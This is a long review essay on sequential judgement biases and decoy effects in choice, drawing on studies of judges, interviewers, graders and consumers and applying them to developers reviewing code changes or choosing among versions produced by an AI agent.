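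Signal detection theory explains why the previous decision affects hard cases more. Loan officers approved 78% of good loans and 62% of bad ones, which is a d′ of only 0.47, compared with 1.5 for the code reviewer in the earlier example. When the evidence is this weak, someone trying to minimize errors should rely heavily on expectations. Expecting 60% of items to be sound instead of 50% raised the code reviewer's approval of flawed items from 23% to 32%, but at a d′ of 0.47 it would raise approval from 41% to 74%. The officers' actual swings were much smaller, so a rejection probably changed their expectations by less than ten points, or they gave their expectations less weight than they should have to minimize errors.

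Umpires alternated at least as much after obvious calls as after difficult ones. The gap was 1.8 points after an obvious pitch and 1.2 after one near the edge of the zone. Rejecting code that does not run might therefore affect a developer's next decision, even though the rejection was easy.

This also counts against the idea of *make-up calls*, in which an umpire who doubts one call compensates the team with the next, because an umpire has nothing to make up for after an obvious call. Umpires also didn't compensate more after mistakes, since the gap was 0.7 points after a wrong call and 1.8 after a correct one.

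These results suggest that an obvious failure can influence the next verdict even though rejecting it takes no thought, but they don't test this directly. The 1.8 points is the difference between calls after obvious strikes and calls after obvious balls (pitches well outside the zone), so obvious strikes could account for most of it. It is also an average over all current pitches, and Chen and colleagues do not report a separate figure for borderline pitches that follow obvious ones, which is the combination a review queue would produce.

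### What made people alternate less

The evidence is clearest for paying officers for accuracy, because the experimenters assigned them to pay schemes at random. One scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one and 10 for any rejection. Another paid 50 for approving a good loan and deducted 100 for approving a bad one. The gap was 8 points under flat pay and roughly zero under both of these schemes. Officers with moderate approval rates still showed a gap of about 5 points, down from 23.

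Flat pay is an unusual baseline because it rewarded officers for approving everything. The comparison may show the effect of giving reviewers a reason to care whether an approval is right, more than the effect of the exact bonus design. Higher stakes did not always help, as umpires alternated their calls slightly more at moments that mattered more to the result of the game.

More experienced asylum judges also alternated less. The gap was 4.8 points for judges with up to eight years on the bench and 1.6 points for judges with more. Individual judges alternated less as their careers went on, so the difference is not only due to which judges stay in the job. More accurate umpires alternated less too. Chen and colleagues point out that experienced people may hold the same mistaken beliefs about chance, but rely on them less because they get clearer evidence from each case.

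The same could be true of loan officers who took longer over an application. From the fitted relationship, the estimated gap is about 13 points for a loan viewed for one minute and about 2 points for one viewed for the average of three and a half minutes. But officers chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may simply have been more careful people.

The evidence that a delay between cases reduces the effect is weaker. Umpires alternated their calls more when no other pitch came between them, and the asylum effect was about twice as large within a day as across consecutive days, but the asylum difference could easily be chance. Similarity between cases seems to matter more. The gap was 6.2 points when two successive asylum applicants had the same nationality and 2.0 when they did not. This is a concern for review queues, where many items may be similar because they come from one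 agent working on one project.

### Is it the gambler's fallacy or contrast?

The gambler's fallacy and contrast would both make decisions alternate. Chen and colleagues tried to separate them by looking at the last two decisions together. The table shows how the chance of approval differs from the chance after two rejections in a row. The baseball figures are for pitches with no interruption between calls.

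| Last two decisions, older one first | Asylum | Loans | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, approve | −5.5 points | −7.5 points | −2.1 points |
| Reject, approve | −3.7 points | −3.2 points | −1.9 points |
| Approve, reject | −0.8 points | −6.9 points | −0.7 points |

Under the gambler's fallacy, two approvals should lower the chance of another approval most, a single recent approval less, and a single older approval least. The asylum and baseball decisions follow this order. If people compared each case only with the one before it, a recent approval would lower the chance as much as two approvals, and an older approval would have no effect. If they were filling a quota, a single approval would have the same effect whether it was recent or older.

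The loan officers' decisions do not fit the prediction of the gambler's fallacy, because an older approval lowered their approval rate more than a recent one did. But the loan data include fewer decisions than the other settings, and the anomaly nearly disappears among officers with moderate approval rates. The more serious problem is that contrast predicts the same order as the fallacy if people also compare the current case, more weakly, with the one two places back. The streaks are therefore useful evidence against quotas but not against contrast.

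The bottom row also shows that people who had rejected two cases in a row were more lenient than people who had approved one and then rejected one. The difference is clear in loans and baseball, but in asylum cases it could be chance.

The other test looked at whether the previous case's quality matters beyond the decision itself, and found no sign of contrast. In the asylum data, judges even granted asylum slightly more often after a stronger case, as Chen and colleagues show in their slides.

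This doesn't rule out contrast, partly because the researchers had to estimate the strength of an asylum case from the applicant's characteristics. A subtler version of the gambler's fallacy also predicts an effect of quality, because people who are certain that the last case was good may expect a bad one more strongly than people who had doubts about it. Either that version or contrast would explain the strong reaction to obvious pitches.

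Speed dating gives more direct support for contrast effects. *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions* (Bhargava and Fisman, 2014) found that people were less likely to say yes to a partner after meeting a more attractive one. Almost all of the effect came from men, and only recent partners had an effect, which is evidence against a quota or gradual learning as the explanation. In Bhargava's 2012 version of the paper, the effect grew steadily with the attractiveness of the previous partner, was larger for moderately attractive partners and weakened with experience.

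These were yes-or-no decisions, so contrast may affect more than ratings. Contrast would produce the steady growth, but people who simply alternated their answers would produce a similar pattern on average, because attractive partners receive more yeses. Dating also has no correct answers, so the result cannot show how many decisions were mistakes.

The stock market allows a better test, because prices show when people change their minds. When a company announces its profits, investors compare them with analysts' forecasts, and the difference is the *earnings surprise*. *A Tough Act to Follow* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2017) examines whether the share price's response to this surprise depends on the surprises that large companies announced the day before.

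For the same earnings news, the return around a company's announcement was 0.53 percentage points lower when the previous day's earnings surprise was in the best tenth than when it was in the worst. Surprises from two or three days earlier had no significant effect. The distortion disappeared over the next 50 trading days, as one would expect if investors were gradually correcting a mistake.

Under the gambler's fallacy, good news from one company should make investors expect worse news from the next. They could trade on that expectation immediately, so the second company's shares should fall the day before its own announcement. Hartzmark and Shue found no such fall. Prices were distorted only once investors saw the second company's results, which points to a contrast effect.

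The study also found that the previous day's news shifted reactions to good and bad results by about the same amount. If reviewers behaved this way, sound and flawed proposals would both look better after an obvious failure, by a similar amount, and reviewers would approve more of both. But share prices combine the judgements of many investors, who decide how much a company is worth rather than whether to approve it. The study is strong evidence that professionals are prone to contrast effects, but it gives little indication of how often these would change a reviewer's verdict.

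### When the order of cases is not random

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings from parole hearings in Israel by eight judges, who took two food breaks a day. The share of favourable rulings started at about 65%, fell to nearly zero by the end of each session and returned to about 65% after a break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of refusing the request.

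The researchers argued that the order of cases had nothing to do with merit. It depended mostly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the judges chose when to take breaks without knowing the details of the next cases. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of credit decisions at a bank, describes critics' objection that the judges might have ordered cases by difficulty. If cases that are hard to win tend to come late, refusals will cluster at the end of a session even if the judges are not tired.

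Even if the order of cases is unrelated to merit, approval rates can fall during a session without judges getting tired, because favourable rulings take longer. They averaged 7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones. At those speeds, a judge can fit eleven rulings into an hour only if at most one is favourable. If judges take breaks by the clock, only sessions made up almost entirely of refusals will reach an eleventh ruling. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to show that the original study had overestimated the size of the effect.

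Logs from a review queue can be misleading in the same way. Suppose software sorts a batch of eight changes with the three broken ones first, and the developer rejects those and approves the other five. The developer approved one of the three changes that followed a rejection and all four that followed an approval. The equation gives a β₁ of +0.67, which would suggest that rejections made the developer stricter, even though the developer might have made the same eight decisions in any order.

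Random ordering prevents this, and where it isn't possible, later outcomes can help. At the bank, software distributed the applications, and the researchers also tested whether repayment rates differed by the time of day the loans were decided. A team with a review queue could similarly test every change later, including the rejected ones, to check whether the changes that came after rejections had more defects to begin with.

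## Does a weak essay or candidate help the one that follows?

In interviews, a weak candidate usually helps the one that follows. Unlike the asylum and loan records, interview data often include independent ratings of the same candidate from several people, so researchers can tell how strong the previous candidate was.

### Interviews in near-random order

Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, studied two German selection processes. One awards a study grant to first-year university students, all from the top 2.5% of their school year. About 48 of them attend each two-day workshop, where eight evaluators interview twelve candidates each. The other is a consulting company's hiring process, where an interviewer typically sees three candidates a day.

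The grant workshops give candidates and evaluators ID numbers more or less at random, and a fixed timetable determines who meets whom and when. At the company, the human resources department sets the timetable. The researchers found no sign in either process that strong candidates tended to follow strong or weak ones. Neither process limits how many candidates an evaluator can support.

Three different people assess each candidate. To study one evaluator's rating, the researchers used the other two ratings as a measure of the candidate's quality. This measure is noisy, and in the grant data its correlation with the evaluator's own rating is only 0.36. But the noise shrinks the apparent effects of the candidate's own quality and the previous candidate's quality by about the same proportion, so the ratio of the two effects is more reliable than either alone.

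Evaluators rated the same candidate lower when the other candidates they saw were better. In the grant interviews, the candidate immediately before influenced the rating about three times as much as the average other candidate. Later candidates also had some influence, apparently because evaluators adjusted their provisional ratings after seeing everyone.

| | Study grant | Consulting company |
|---|---|---|
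| Interviews in the data | 29,466 | 8,423 |
| Interviews per evaluator | 12 over two days | Usually 3 in a day |
| Share of yes votes | 37% | 31% |
| Change in the chance of a yes after a yes, compared with after a no | −5.7 points | −13.1 points |
| Effect of the previous candidate's quality, relative to the candidate's own | 25% | 45% |

The 13-point hiring gap is about 40% of the average rate of yes votes. It means that roughly 35% of candidates got a yes when the previous candidate got a no, and 22% when the previous candidate got a yes. Gaps of this size would reverse about 2.7% of the grant votes and 5.6% of the hiring votes, by the formula that Chen and colleagues applied to judges.

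The effect is probably larger in hiring because the sequences are shorter. In the grant interviews, the gap shrank from about 10 points in an evaluator's second and third interviews to about 3 points in the last three. Neither experience from earlier workshops nor interviewer training made a difference. In the asylum courts, by contrast, judges alternated less as their careers went on.

The errors affected the final decisions. Each candidate had three assessments, two of which could follow another candidate's. For each of those two preceding candidates who received a yes, the chance of winning a grant fell by 4.3 percentage points, from an average of 25%. Job offers fell by a similar proportion. Adding interviewers reduces the effect only slowly. In the researchers' simulations, both organisations needed about ten interviews per candidate to halve the effect on final decisions.

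Warning evaluators did not measurably help either. In early 2023, the grant organisation began explaining contrast effects in its briefings and suggesting ways to counter them. The gap did not change significantly, and the estimates rule out a reduction of half or more.

### Contrast or expectation?

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Radbruch and Schiprowski had a good measure of the previous case's quality, and they found that it still mattered after they accounted for the previous decision. This counts against the simple gambler's fallacy, but not against the subtler version in which quality also matters.

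The company's interviewers also gave separate scores for cognitive skills, such as mathematics, and non-cognitive skills, such as teamwork. Strong cognitive skills in the previous candidate lowered the next candidate's cognitive score almost three times as much as strong non-cognitive skills did. A general feeling that a weak candidate is due should lower both scores. The non-cognitive scores showed a similar pattern, but the difference there could be due to chance.

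If code reviewers behave the same way, a change that does not run should mainly make them more impressed that the next one does, and should do less to make a missing safety check look acceptable. A reviewer who gives one overall verdict might still let being impressed that the code runs outweigh concern about the missing check.

The results for streaks are also evidence against the gambler's fallacy, because two yes votes in a row did not reduce the chance of another yes any more than a single one did. Gradual learning of the standard also fits the results poorly, because its effect should depend on all the earlier candidates, regardless of order, and should be smaller for experienced evaluators.

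The researchers favour a memory-based explanation, in which evaluators compare each candidate with a standard formed from the earlier candidates they recall, and most easily recall those who were recent and similar. In the grant data, the gap was about 8 points when the previous candidate resembled the current one more than the candidate two places back did, and about 2 points when the previous candidate resembled the current one less. The researchers measured similarity by gender, field of study, migration background and whether the candidates' parents had been to university.

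Memory also explains why a candidate seen 45 to 90 minutes earlier had more influence if the evaluator had interviewed no one else in between. The gap roughly halved when an hour or more separated two interviews, and it almost disappeared overnight. But an intervening candidate seems to weaken the comparison more than the same wait alone. In a simulation, reordering the grant interviews to separate similar candidates reduced the gap by about 40%.

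Most of the previous candidate's influence came from pairs who differed greatly in quality. That is a reason to worry about obvious failures, such as code that does not run, but the grant applicants had all passed a demanding selection, so none of them was that weak.

### Balancing the day's scores

In *Daily Horizons*, Simonsohn and Gino (2013) found a related pattern in 9,323 interviews of MBA applicants at an American business school. The 31 interviewers saw an average of 4.5 applicants a day and scored each from 1 to 5. When the average score of the day's earlier applicants was one point higher, the next applicant's score was about 0.1 lower. A typical difference in that average between days changed an applicant's score by 0.075 points, as much as a 30-point difference on the GMAT, the standard admission test.

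Their explanation is *narrow bracketing*, in which interviewers treat each day's applicants as a separate pool and try to give that pool a typical set of scores. An interviewer who expects to recommend half of all applicants may hesitate to recommend four in a single day, even though strong and weak days would balance out over a year. This is the same as the quota mechanism, but without an imposed quota.

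The researchers preferred this explanation to contrast for two reasons. The effect grew during the day, as expected if interviewers were running out of chances to balance their scores. It was also weaker, and not statistically significant, in the separate scores for qualities such as communication skills. They argued that contrast should be at least as strong there, because an eloquent applicant makes an inarticulate one stand out.

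Neither finding rules out contrast. Simonsohn and Gino acknowledge that contrast could also grow during the day. When they averaged the separate scores, the estimated effect was −0.051, more than half the −0.088 estimated for the overall score. The data are too noisy to distinguish the smaller estimate from either zero or the full effect. The German hiring data do show an influence on separate scores.

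Both mechanisms may be real. The MBA study measured the combined influence of all the day's earlier applicants, whereas the German study could isolate the influence of the previous one. In the grant data, the previous candidate and the average quality of the other candidates each had an effect. The previous candidate's influence shrank over the sequence, while the balancing effect in the MBA interviews grew.

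The two explanations lead to different predictions for the batch of eight code changes. Suppose the developer sees the three broken changes first, then the four good ones, and the flawed payment change last. If only the immediately preceding item matters, the broken changes are too far back to help the payment change. If the developer is trying to approve about half of the batch, the three rejections still count, and the payment change follows four approvals and three rejections, which feels balanced. If a filter had removed the broken changes, the payment change would have followed four approvals and no rejections, and the developer would have been more reluctant to approve it.

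### Middling work after good or bad work

Experiments on marking test contrast more directly, because the experimenter chooses what comes first. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) reviews several in which people marked a middling essay after stronger or weaker ones. In Hales and Tokar's experiment, college students gave the same mediocre essays significantly higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. Daly and Dickson-Markman (1982) and Spear (1997) also found contrast. *Marking consistency over time* reports that in Spear's study, weaker work was marked more harshly when it followed good work.

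In 1984, Hughes and Keeling gave markers model essays as a fixed standard, but the contrast effect persisted, according to a bibliography quoted by RayS (2011) in *Research*. Markers may not have consulted the model essays each time, or they may still have had the previous essay in mind. Reference examples may therefore protect code reviewers less than the theories suggest.

Expertise does not prevent contrast effects. UBC's *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012) describes an experiment with physicians who train other doctors. Those who had just watched poor performances graded borderline ones 30% to 100% better than those who had just watched good performances, depending on the patient case. This is relevant to review queues, where the items that matter are those close to the line between pass and fail.

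But these studies compare marks given after good work with marks given after bad work, without a neutral baseline. Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, criticised the standard design as ambiguous and compared it with alternatives. In their experiment, 123 students rated an average lecture after seeing two good lectures, two poor ones or none.

Experiments with a neutral comparison suggest that a weak item raises the score of the one after it and a good item lowers it. In *Relatively speaking* (2015), Yeates and colleagues showed 61 clinicians videos of good, borderline and poor performances in different orders. A good performance scored 5.01 on average after a poor one, against 4.36 without that comparison. A borderline performance scored 2.96 after a good one, against 3.55 without it. Clinicians also seemed to average over several recent performances,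 so a bad item might affect more than just the next one.

Bravo and Kravitz (1996), in *Context effects in performance appraisals*, asked 207 students to evaluate three instructors from written scripts. The first two scripts set the context, and a control group saw a random mixture. Ratings of an average instructor showed contrast, rising after bad instructors and falling after good ones. The bad context had the larger effect, which makes this some of the most relevant evidence that a weak candidate helps the next one. However, the instructors were imaginary, and the ratings had no consequences.

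### Late in the pile

An item's position in the grading order can also affect its mark, regardless of the item just before it. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, analysed marks at a large American university that uses Canvas, a system for submitting and grading coursework. Assignments graded later received lower scores and more negative, less polite comments, and students asked for more of them to be regraded.

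Canvas sorts submissions by surname unless the grader changes the setting. In alphabetical order, a student whose surname begins with A is graded eighth on average, and one whose surname begins with Z is graded fortieth. Students with surnames from U to Z scored about 0.6 points out of 100 lower than those at the start of the alphabet, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. When graders worked from Z to A, students with early surnames scored lower instead, so the gap is probably not explained by students with late surnames handing in worse work.

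Pei and colleagues see the extra regrade requests as a sign that grading became less accurate. They may be right, but students also have more reason to complain when their marks are lower, even if the marks are fair. So it is unclear whether graders get worse at telling good work from bad later in a batch, or only apply a harsher standard.

Putting three broken changes at the front of a review queue moves every other change three places back. If reviewers become stricter as they go, this should slightly reduce false approvals, working against contrast, which should increase them. The effect of position may be small here, though, because rejecting three changes in a few seconds each is much less tiring than grading three essays.

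Position also matters because judges avoid the extremes of a scale until they have worked out how to use it, according to Unkelbach (2014) in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*. Good performances therefore get lower ratings at the beginning than they would later, and bad ones get higher ratings. A code reviewer who can only approve or reject has no middle option, but one who can also ask for changes may do so too often early on.

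### When the next score moves the same way

The opposite pattern appears in gymnastics. Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison*, found that gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics tended to score higher after a high-scoring gymnast. Successive scores correlated at 0.31 after the researchers adjusted for order of appearance, which was related to ability. Part of that correlation would reflect real similarity if gymnasts of similar ability still tended to appear close together. The experiment on perceived nationality is stronger evidence that judges move a score toward the previous one, because it varied what they believed about the gymnasts.

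Essay marking outside the laboratory can show assimilation too. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* analyses 67,500 essays from a Chinese university entrance exam, which 88 trained raters marked over five days. A computer distributed the essays at random, so good essays did not arrive together, but raters still gave higher marks when more of their previous nine marks had been high. This effect was weaker among more experienced raters. Attali had earlier found an effect in the same direction among professional raters of another large test, and it was weaker after longer gaps between essays.

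One explanation is that professionals mark so quickly and habitually that the previous score carries over to the next. Another is that a rater's leniency drifts over the day. During a lenient hour, the previous nine marks and the next one will all be high, even if no mark influenced another. The analysis accounts for differences between raters' averages, but that may not remove swings within one rater's work. The German interview study avoids this problem by using other people's ratings to measure the previous candidate's quality.

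This difference in method matters because, in the face-rating experiment, ratings moved away from the previous face's quality but towards the score that face had received. A study of successive scores mixes these two effects with any drift in leniency, so it could show assimilation where a study of quality would show contrast.

Sports judges can also show contrast. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* found that divers at the 2012 and 2016 Games scored higher after a poor performance. Both sports have trained judges who give numerical scores in sequence, so those features alone cannot determine whether judges show contrast or assimilation.

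Perceived similarity is a promising explanation, since selective accessibility predicts assimilation, where a judgement moves towards the earlier performance, when the two performances seem alike. Yet in the German interviews, the contrast was stronger between candidates with similar backgrounds. Both could be true if evaluators think of an earlier candidate because of a similar background, and the difference in quality then determines whether their judgement moves towards or away from that candidate. Radbruch and Schiprowski allow that small differences in quality could produce assimilation, but think it unlikely when evaluators are trying to tell candidates apart.

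On this reading, a broken change is most likely to make the next one look better when the same agent wrote both for similar tasks. The shared origin would make the failure easy to recall, and the large difference in quality would make the next change stand out. None of these studies tested that prediction.

### From candidates to code changes

Reviewing a batch from one agent resembles a day of interviews because the reviewer sees a short run of similar items, often with no long break between them, and decides whether each is good enough. Contrast does not require a limited number of places, since it occurred in the grant interviews even though the workshops could admit any number of candidates. But those evaluators knew that the grant was highly selective, which gave them a reason to turn down good candidates. A developer with eight good changes has no comparable reason to turn any of them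 down.

A bigger difference is that essay markers and gymnastics judges give numbers, which may be more open to anchoring than plain verdicts. Even a yes vote for the study grant was a rating of at least eight out of ten. Marks are also used to rank people, so comparing essays is part of the marker's job, whereas a code reviewer doesn't need to rank the changes.

Code reviewers can also test a proposal, for example by running it with a negative payment, while interviewers have little besides their impression of the candidate. The previous proposal should have little influence on a reviewer who runs such tests, but reviewers with a long queue often decide quickly and rely more on impressions.

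In interviews, the researchers also have no test of which candidates are suitable. They can show that a vote depended on the previous candidate, but not how many of the extra yes votes went to unsuitable candidates, or whether weak predecessors made evaluators worse at telling good candidates from bad ones.

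## Does an inferior option shown alongside make a similar one more attractive?

It can, when people must pick one option and can see at a glance that the inferior one is a worse version of another. A developer sometimes asks an agent for several versions of the same change and keeps only one, whereas interviewers and essay markers judge each candidate or essay separately.

Suppose an agent offers two versions of a program that prepares monthly invoices. The fast version takes 20 seconds, but its tests check only half of its code. The slow version takes 50 seconds, and its tests check 90% of its code. The agent then adds a third version, which is as well tested as the slow one but takes 60 seconds, so nobody has a reason to choose it over the 50-second version.

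One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The slow version dominates its slower copy, but the fast version does not, because it is less well tested than the copy. The slower copy is therefore *asymmetrically dominated*, which means that one option in the set dominates it and another doesn't. Researchers call the slow version the *target*, the fast version the *competitor* and the slower copy the *decoy*. The decoy effect is a rise in the target's share of choices when the decoy is added.

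Such a rise violates a principle called *regularity*. If a small set S is part of a larger set L, then for every option x in S,

P(x; S) ≥ P(x; L)

where P(x; S) is the probability that someone choosing from S picks x. In words, adding options to a set can't make anyone more likely to choose an option that was already there. If 45% of developers choose the slow version when there are two versions, at most 45% should choose it when there are three. A developer who prefers the fast version to the slow one might switch to a new version, but has no obvious reason to switch to the slow one.

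Regularity has sensible exceptions. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish on a menu may order it once a more expensive one is added, and a developer who always rules out the slowest version would behave similarly. But regularity is a weak requirement, and most mathematical models of choice include it. In 1977 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce remarked that it was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted.

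### How a worse copy can change a choice

*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) contradicted the assumption that adding an option can't increase the share of people who choose an existing one. In the study, 153 business students made choices within six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Each option had two attributes, such as price and quality. Some students saw a decoy next to the two main options, and it was inferior to one of them, the target. The target's share was higher with the decoy in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The average gain was 9.2 percentage points, though only about 2% of choices went to the decoy.

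The researchers tried four kinds of decoy. The table shows what each looked like in the choice between beers, where the target was cheaper and the competitor was better, and how much each helped the target on average across the products.

| Option | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 | Average gain for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 | |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 | |
| Decoy of lower quality | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
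| Decoy of much lower quality | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Dearer decoy | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |
| Decoy both dearer and of lower quality | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |

Decoys worked best when they were worse than the target on the target's weak attribute, which was quality for the cheap beer. The slow invoice program's weak attribute is speed, so adding a slower copy should help it more than adding a less well-tested copy.

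One explanation, similar to the range part of range-frequency theory, is that a beer rated 40 widens the range of quality, so the 20-point gap between target and competitor looks smaller. But a beer rated 30 widens the range further and had no greater effect, so range can't fully explain the effect. Making the decoy worse therefore doesn't necessarily make the target more attractive.

The researchers suggested several other explanations. People may save effort by making the easy comparison, between target and decoy, and choosing the winner. They may count how many comparisons each option wins. Or they may assume that every option offered is popular with someone, and infer from two similar options that many people like that type. A developer might similarly take two versions of one plan as a sign that the plan is good.

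The effect was much smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks after the first test, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues think many students repeated their earlier choices, which would hide part of the effect.

### Mouldy oranges and diluted drinks

In these experiments, people saw every attribute as a number or a short rating. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) asked whether the effect would still occur when people could see or taste what they were choosing. They ran 19 tests in which at least one attribute was conveyed by a photograph, a flavour or something else other than a number. In one, people chose between an apple and an orange, with or without a mouldy orange also on offer. In others, they chose between hotel rooms shown in photographs, or between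 jelly beans in flavours such as cherry and plum, with a pepper-flavoured decoy.

None of the 19 tests showed a significant decoy effect. The target's share rose in three, stayed the same in two and fell in fourteen. It fell by about six percentage points in a simple average across the tests, but the decoy took about 6% of choices. The competitor's share therefore hardly changed on average, and most of the target's losses could have come from people who picked the decoy instead.

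To test whether numbers made the difference, the researchers offered 507 people a choice between gambles. The safer one gave a 73% chance of winning $197, and the riskier one a 28% chance of $516. The decoy gave a 23% chance of $507, so it was worse than the risky gamble on both counts. When people saw the odds as numbers, the decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When they saw the odds as the shaded part of a wheel, it raised the share only from 24% to 26%. In a second experiment, with 791 people and slightly different gambles, the share rose from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels.

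In both experiments, the results were almost the same whether people saw the odds as a wheel or as a number, once the decoy was present. The two formats differed mainly in how popular the risky gamble was without the decoy. So the results show that the decoy did not make the risky gamble more popular when people saw a wheel, but they don't explain why, without the decoy, people liked that gamble less when its odds appeared as a number.

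The pattern was similar for televisions. When people saw numerical ratings of picture quality, a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. When they saw sample pictures instead, the share fell from 53% to 35%, although this fall could be due to chance and did not recur in a much larger survey. In another experiment, people rated the pictures before choosing, and the decoy raised the target's share slightly, from 34% to 41%. But there was no decoy effect when people estimated the odds on the wheels before choosing between gambles, so it is unclear whether putting a number on what they see is enough to produce one.

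Across all their experiments, Frederick and colleagues found a significant effect in four of the five comparisons that used only numbers, and in two of the five that combined numbers with pictures or words. They found no significant effect in the other 27, including their attempts to repeat five published results with realistic options. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce the effect, using 23 types of product, and obtained only 11 reliable effects.

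Sometimes a decoy made the option it resembled less popular, which Frederick and colleagues call the *repulsion effect*. In one test, people tasted a cherry drink, a grape drink and a grape drink at half strength. Adding the diluted drink lowered the share choosing ordinary grape from 53% to 39%, but only 6% chose the diluted drink, so some people must have switched to cherry. That result was borderline statistically significant. The clearest case was bottled water, where adding an option called Duck Fart Spring Water cut the share choosing an ordinary spring water from 70% to 52%.

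The usual explanation is *tainting*, in which the bad option draws attention to a weakness it shares with its neighbour or makes the whole type seem worse. In a thought experiment mentioned by Frederick and colleagues, the economist David Kreps suggested that thinking about mediocre French food might make excellent French food less appealing. For the invoice program, seeing the slower copy might remind the developer that the version it resembles is also slow, which would favour the fast one. Tainting therefore resembles assimilation, whereas the decoy effect resembles contrast with a similar but worse option.

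In *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice*, Spektor, Kellen and Klauer found repulsion in choices based on preference, after earlier experiments had found it in judgements of size. So a worse copy of an option can make the original either more or less attractive, and knowing that the copy is worse isn't enough to predict which.

### Five conditions that weaken the effect

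Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014. They accepted that others had generalised the effect too widely, but argued that many of the failed tests lacked the conditions it needs. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, a later study, summarises the conditions that they thought would inhibit it. Applied to the two invoice programs, they are:

- The developer already has a strong preference. Someone who needs the invoices within 30 seconds will take the fast version whatever else is on offer.
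- The dominance is hard to see. The developer doesn't notice that the slower copy is simply a worse version of the slow one.
- People value the attributes very differently. If half the team cares only about speed and the other half only about tests, few people are undecided enough to be swayed.
- People strongly dislike the decoy. A copy that deletes customer records may put them off anything that looks like it.
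- People like the decoy enough to choose it, so it takes votes from the target.

Several of these conditions could explain the results with realistic options. Many people already know whether they prefer apples to oranges, and a mouldy orange is disgusting. In the hotel test, 13% of people chose the decoy, which suggests that they did not see it was inferior or did not care.

The results for the gambles are harder to explain this way. The options were the same in both formats, and hardly anyone chose the decoy in either, so people apparently saw that it was worse. They also estimated the odds on the wheels accurately. Huber and colleagues argued that people may process pictures differently from numbers. That would explain the result, but it would also mean that the format matters.

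Trendl and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between films by title, and took care to meet all the conditions in the reply. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), they found an effect of precisely zero. The effect is real and easy to produce with simple numerical options, but its supporters have struggled to predict which realistic choices will show it.

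### When the effect appears and when it vanishes

The largest recent test found the attraction effect in almost every condition. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, fixed their methods and planned analyses before collecting data from 2,293 people. Participants chose between products such as laptops, paper towels and apartments. Most saw a decoy, and the researchers varied whether the attributes appeared as numbers or bars, the layout of the information and each option's position on the screen.

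They measured the effect by the *relative share of the target*, which is the number of people choosing the target divided by the number choosing either the target or the competitor. Each main option served as the target equally often, so the relative share should be 0.5 if the decoy has no effect. It was significantly above 0.5 in 23 of the 24 combinations of format, arrangement and position. The average was about 0.6, which means people chose the target about one and a half times as often as the competitor. Assuming a decoy helps either option equally, it raised the target's share by about ten percentage points, close to the average from 1982.

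The effect was stronger with numbers than with bars, with relative shares of 0.62 and 0.58, but clear with both. The order of the options mattered more. The relative share was 0.66 when the decoy came first, the target second and the competitor third, but only 0.56 or 0.57 when the competitor was between the other two. People probably compare neighbouring options more readily, and the target looks good compared with the decoy.

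Bars may work differently from the mouldy oranges because a bar, like a number, shows a quantity. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* distinguishes visual attributes that people can see as amounts, such as a bottle's volume, from qualities such as colour, which have no natural scale. A shopper can tell at once that one bar is shorter than another, but not how much worse one flavour is.

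That distinction can't explain why wheels failed, since the shaded part of a wheel is also a quantity. Two other studies suggest that what matters is which comparisons people find easy. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* points out that a decoy may be asymmetric in its attributes but not in how people judge it. For example, when people have to pick the rectangle with the largest area, a decoy can be wider than the competitor and still have a smaller area than both main options, so someone who judges only by area sees it as worse than both.

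The study uses a simple counting model to show why this matters. An option gets one point for each other option it beats, and nothing for a loss or a tie. The developer in the invoice example can't decide between the fast and slow versions, so neither gets a point. The slow version gets a point for beating its slower copy. If the developer also can't decide between the fast version and the slower copy, the slow version wins by one point to zero. If the third version is instead so bad that it loses to both, the fast and slow versions get one point each and remain tied.

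Experiments with shapes fit the model. Rectangles arranged in a triangle, a format in which some earlier studies had found repulsion, produced no overall effect. When the shapes were star-like and their two attributes were hard to trade off against each other, the target beat the decoy much more clearly than the competitor did, and a decoy effect appeared in the same triangular arrangement.

Rath and Marupudi (2025), in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*, tested the same idea with numbers. In their first experiment, 30 participants chose between metal discs, looking for the lowest price per unit area. They saw each price as a number but judged the area by eye, and the relative share of the target was 0.59. In the second experiment, people chose between fractions, which let the researchers control how hard each comparison was. The decoy had an effect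 when it was hard to compare with the competitor but not when that comparison was easy, so presenting options as numbers is not enough to produce the effect.

In *Explaining the Attraction Effect*, Sternthal proposes that people turn to the comparison between target and decoy when the main choice is ambiguous, and don't need it when the choice is clear.

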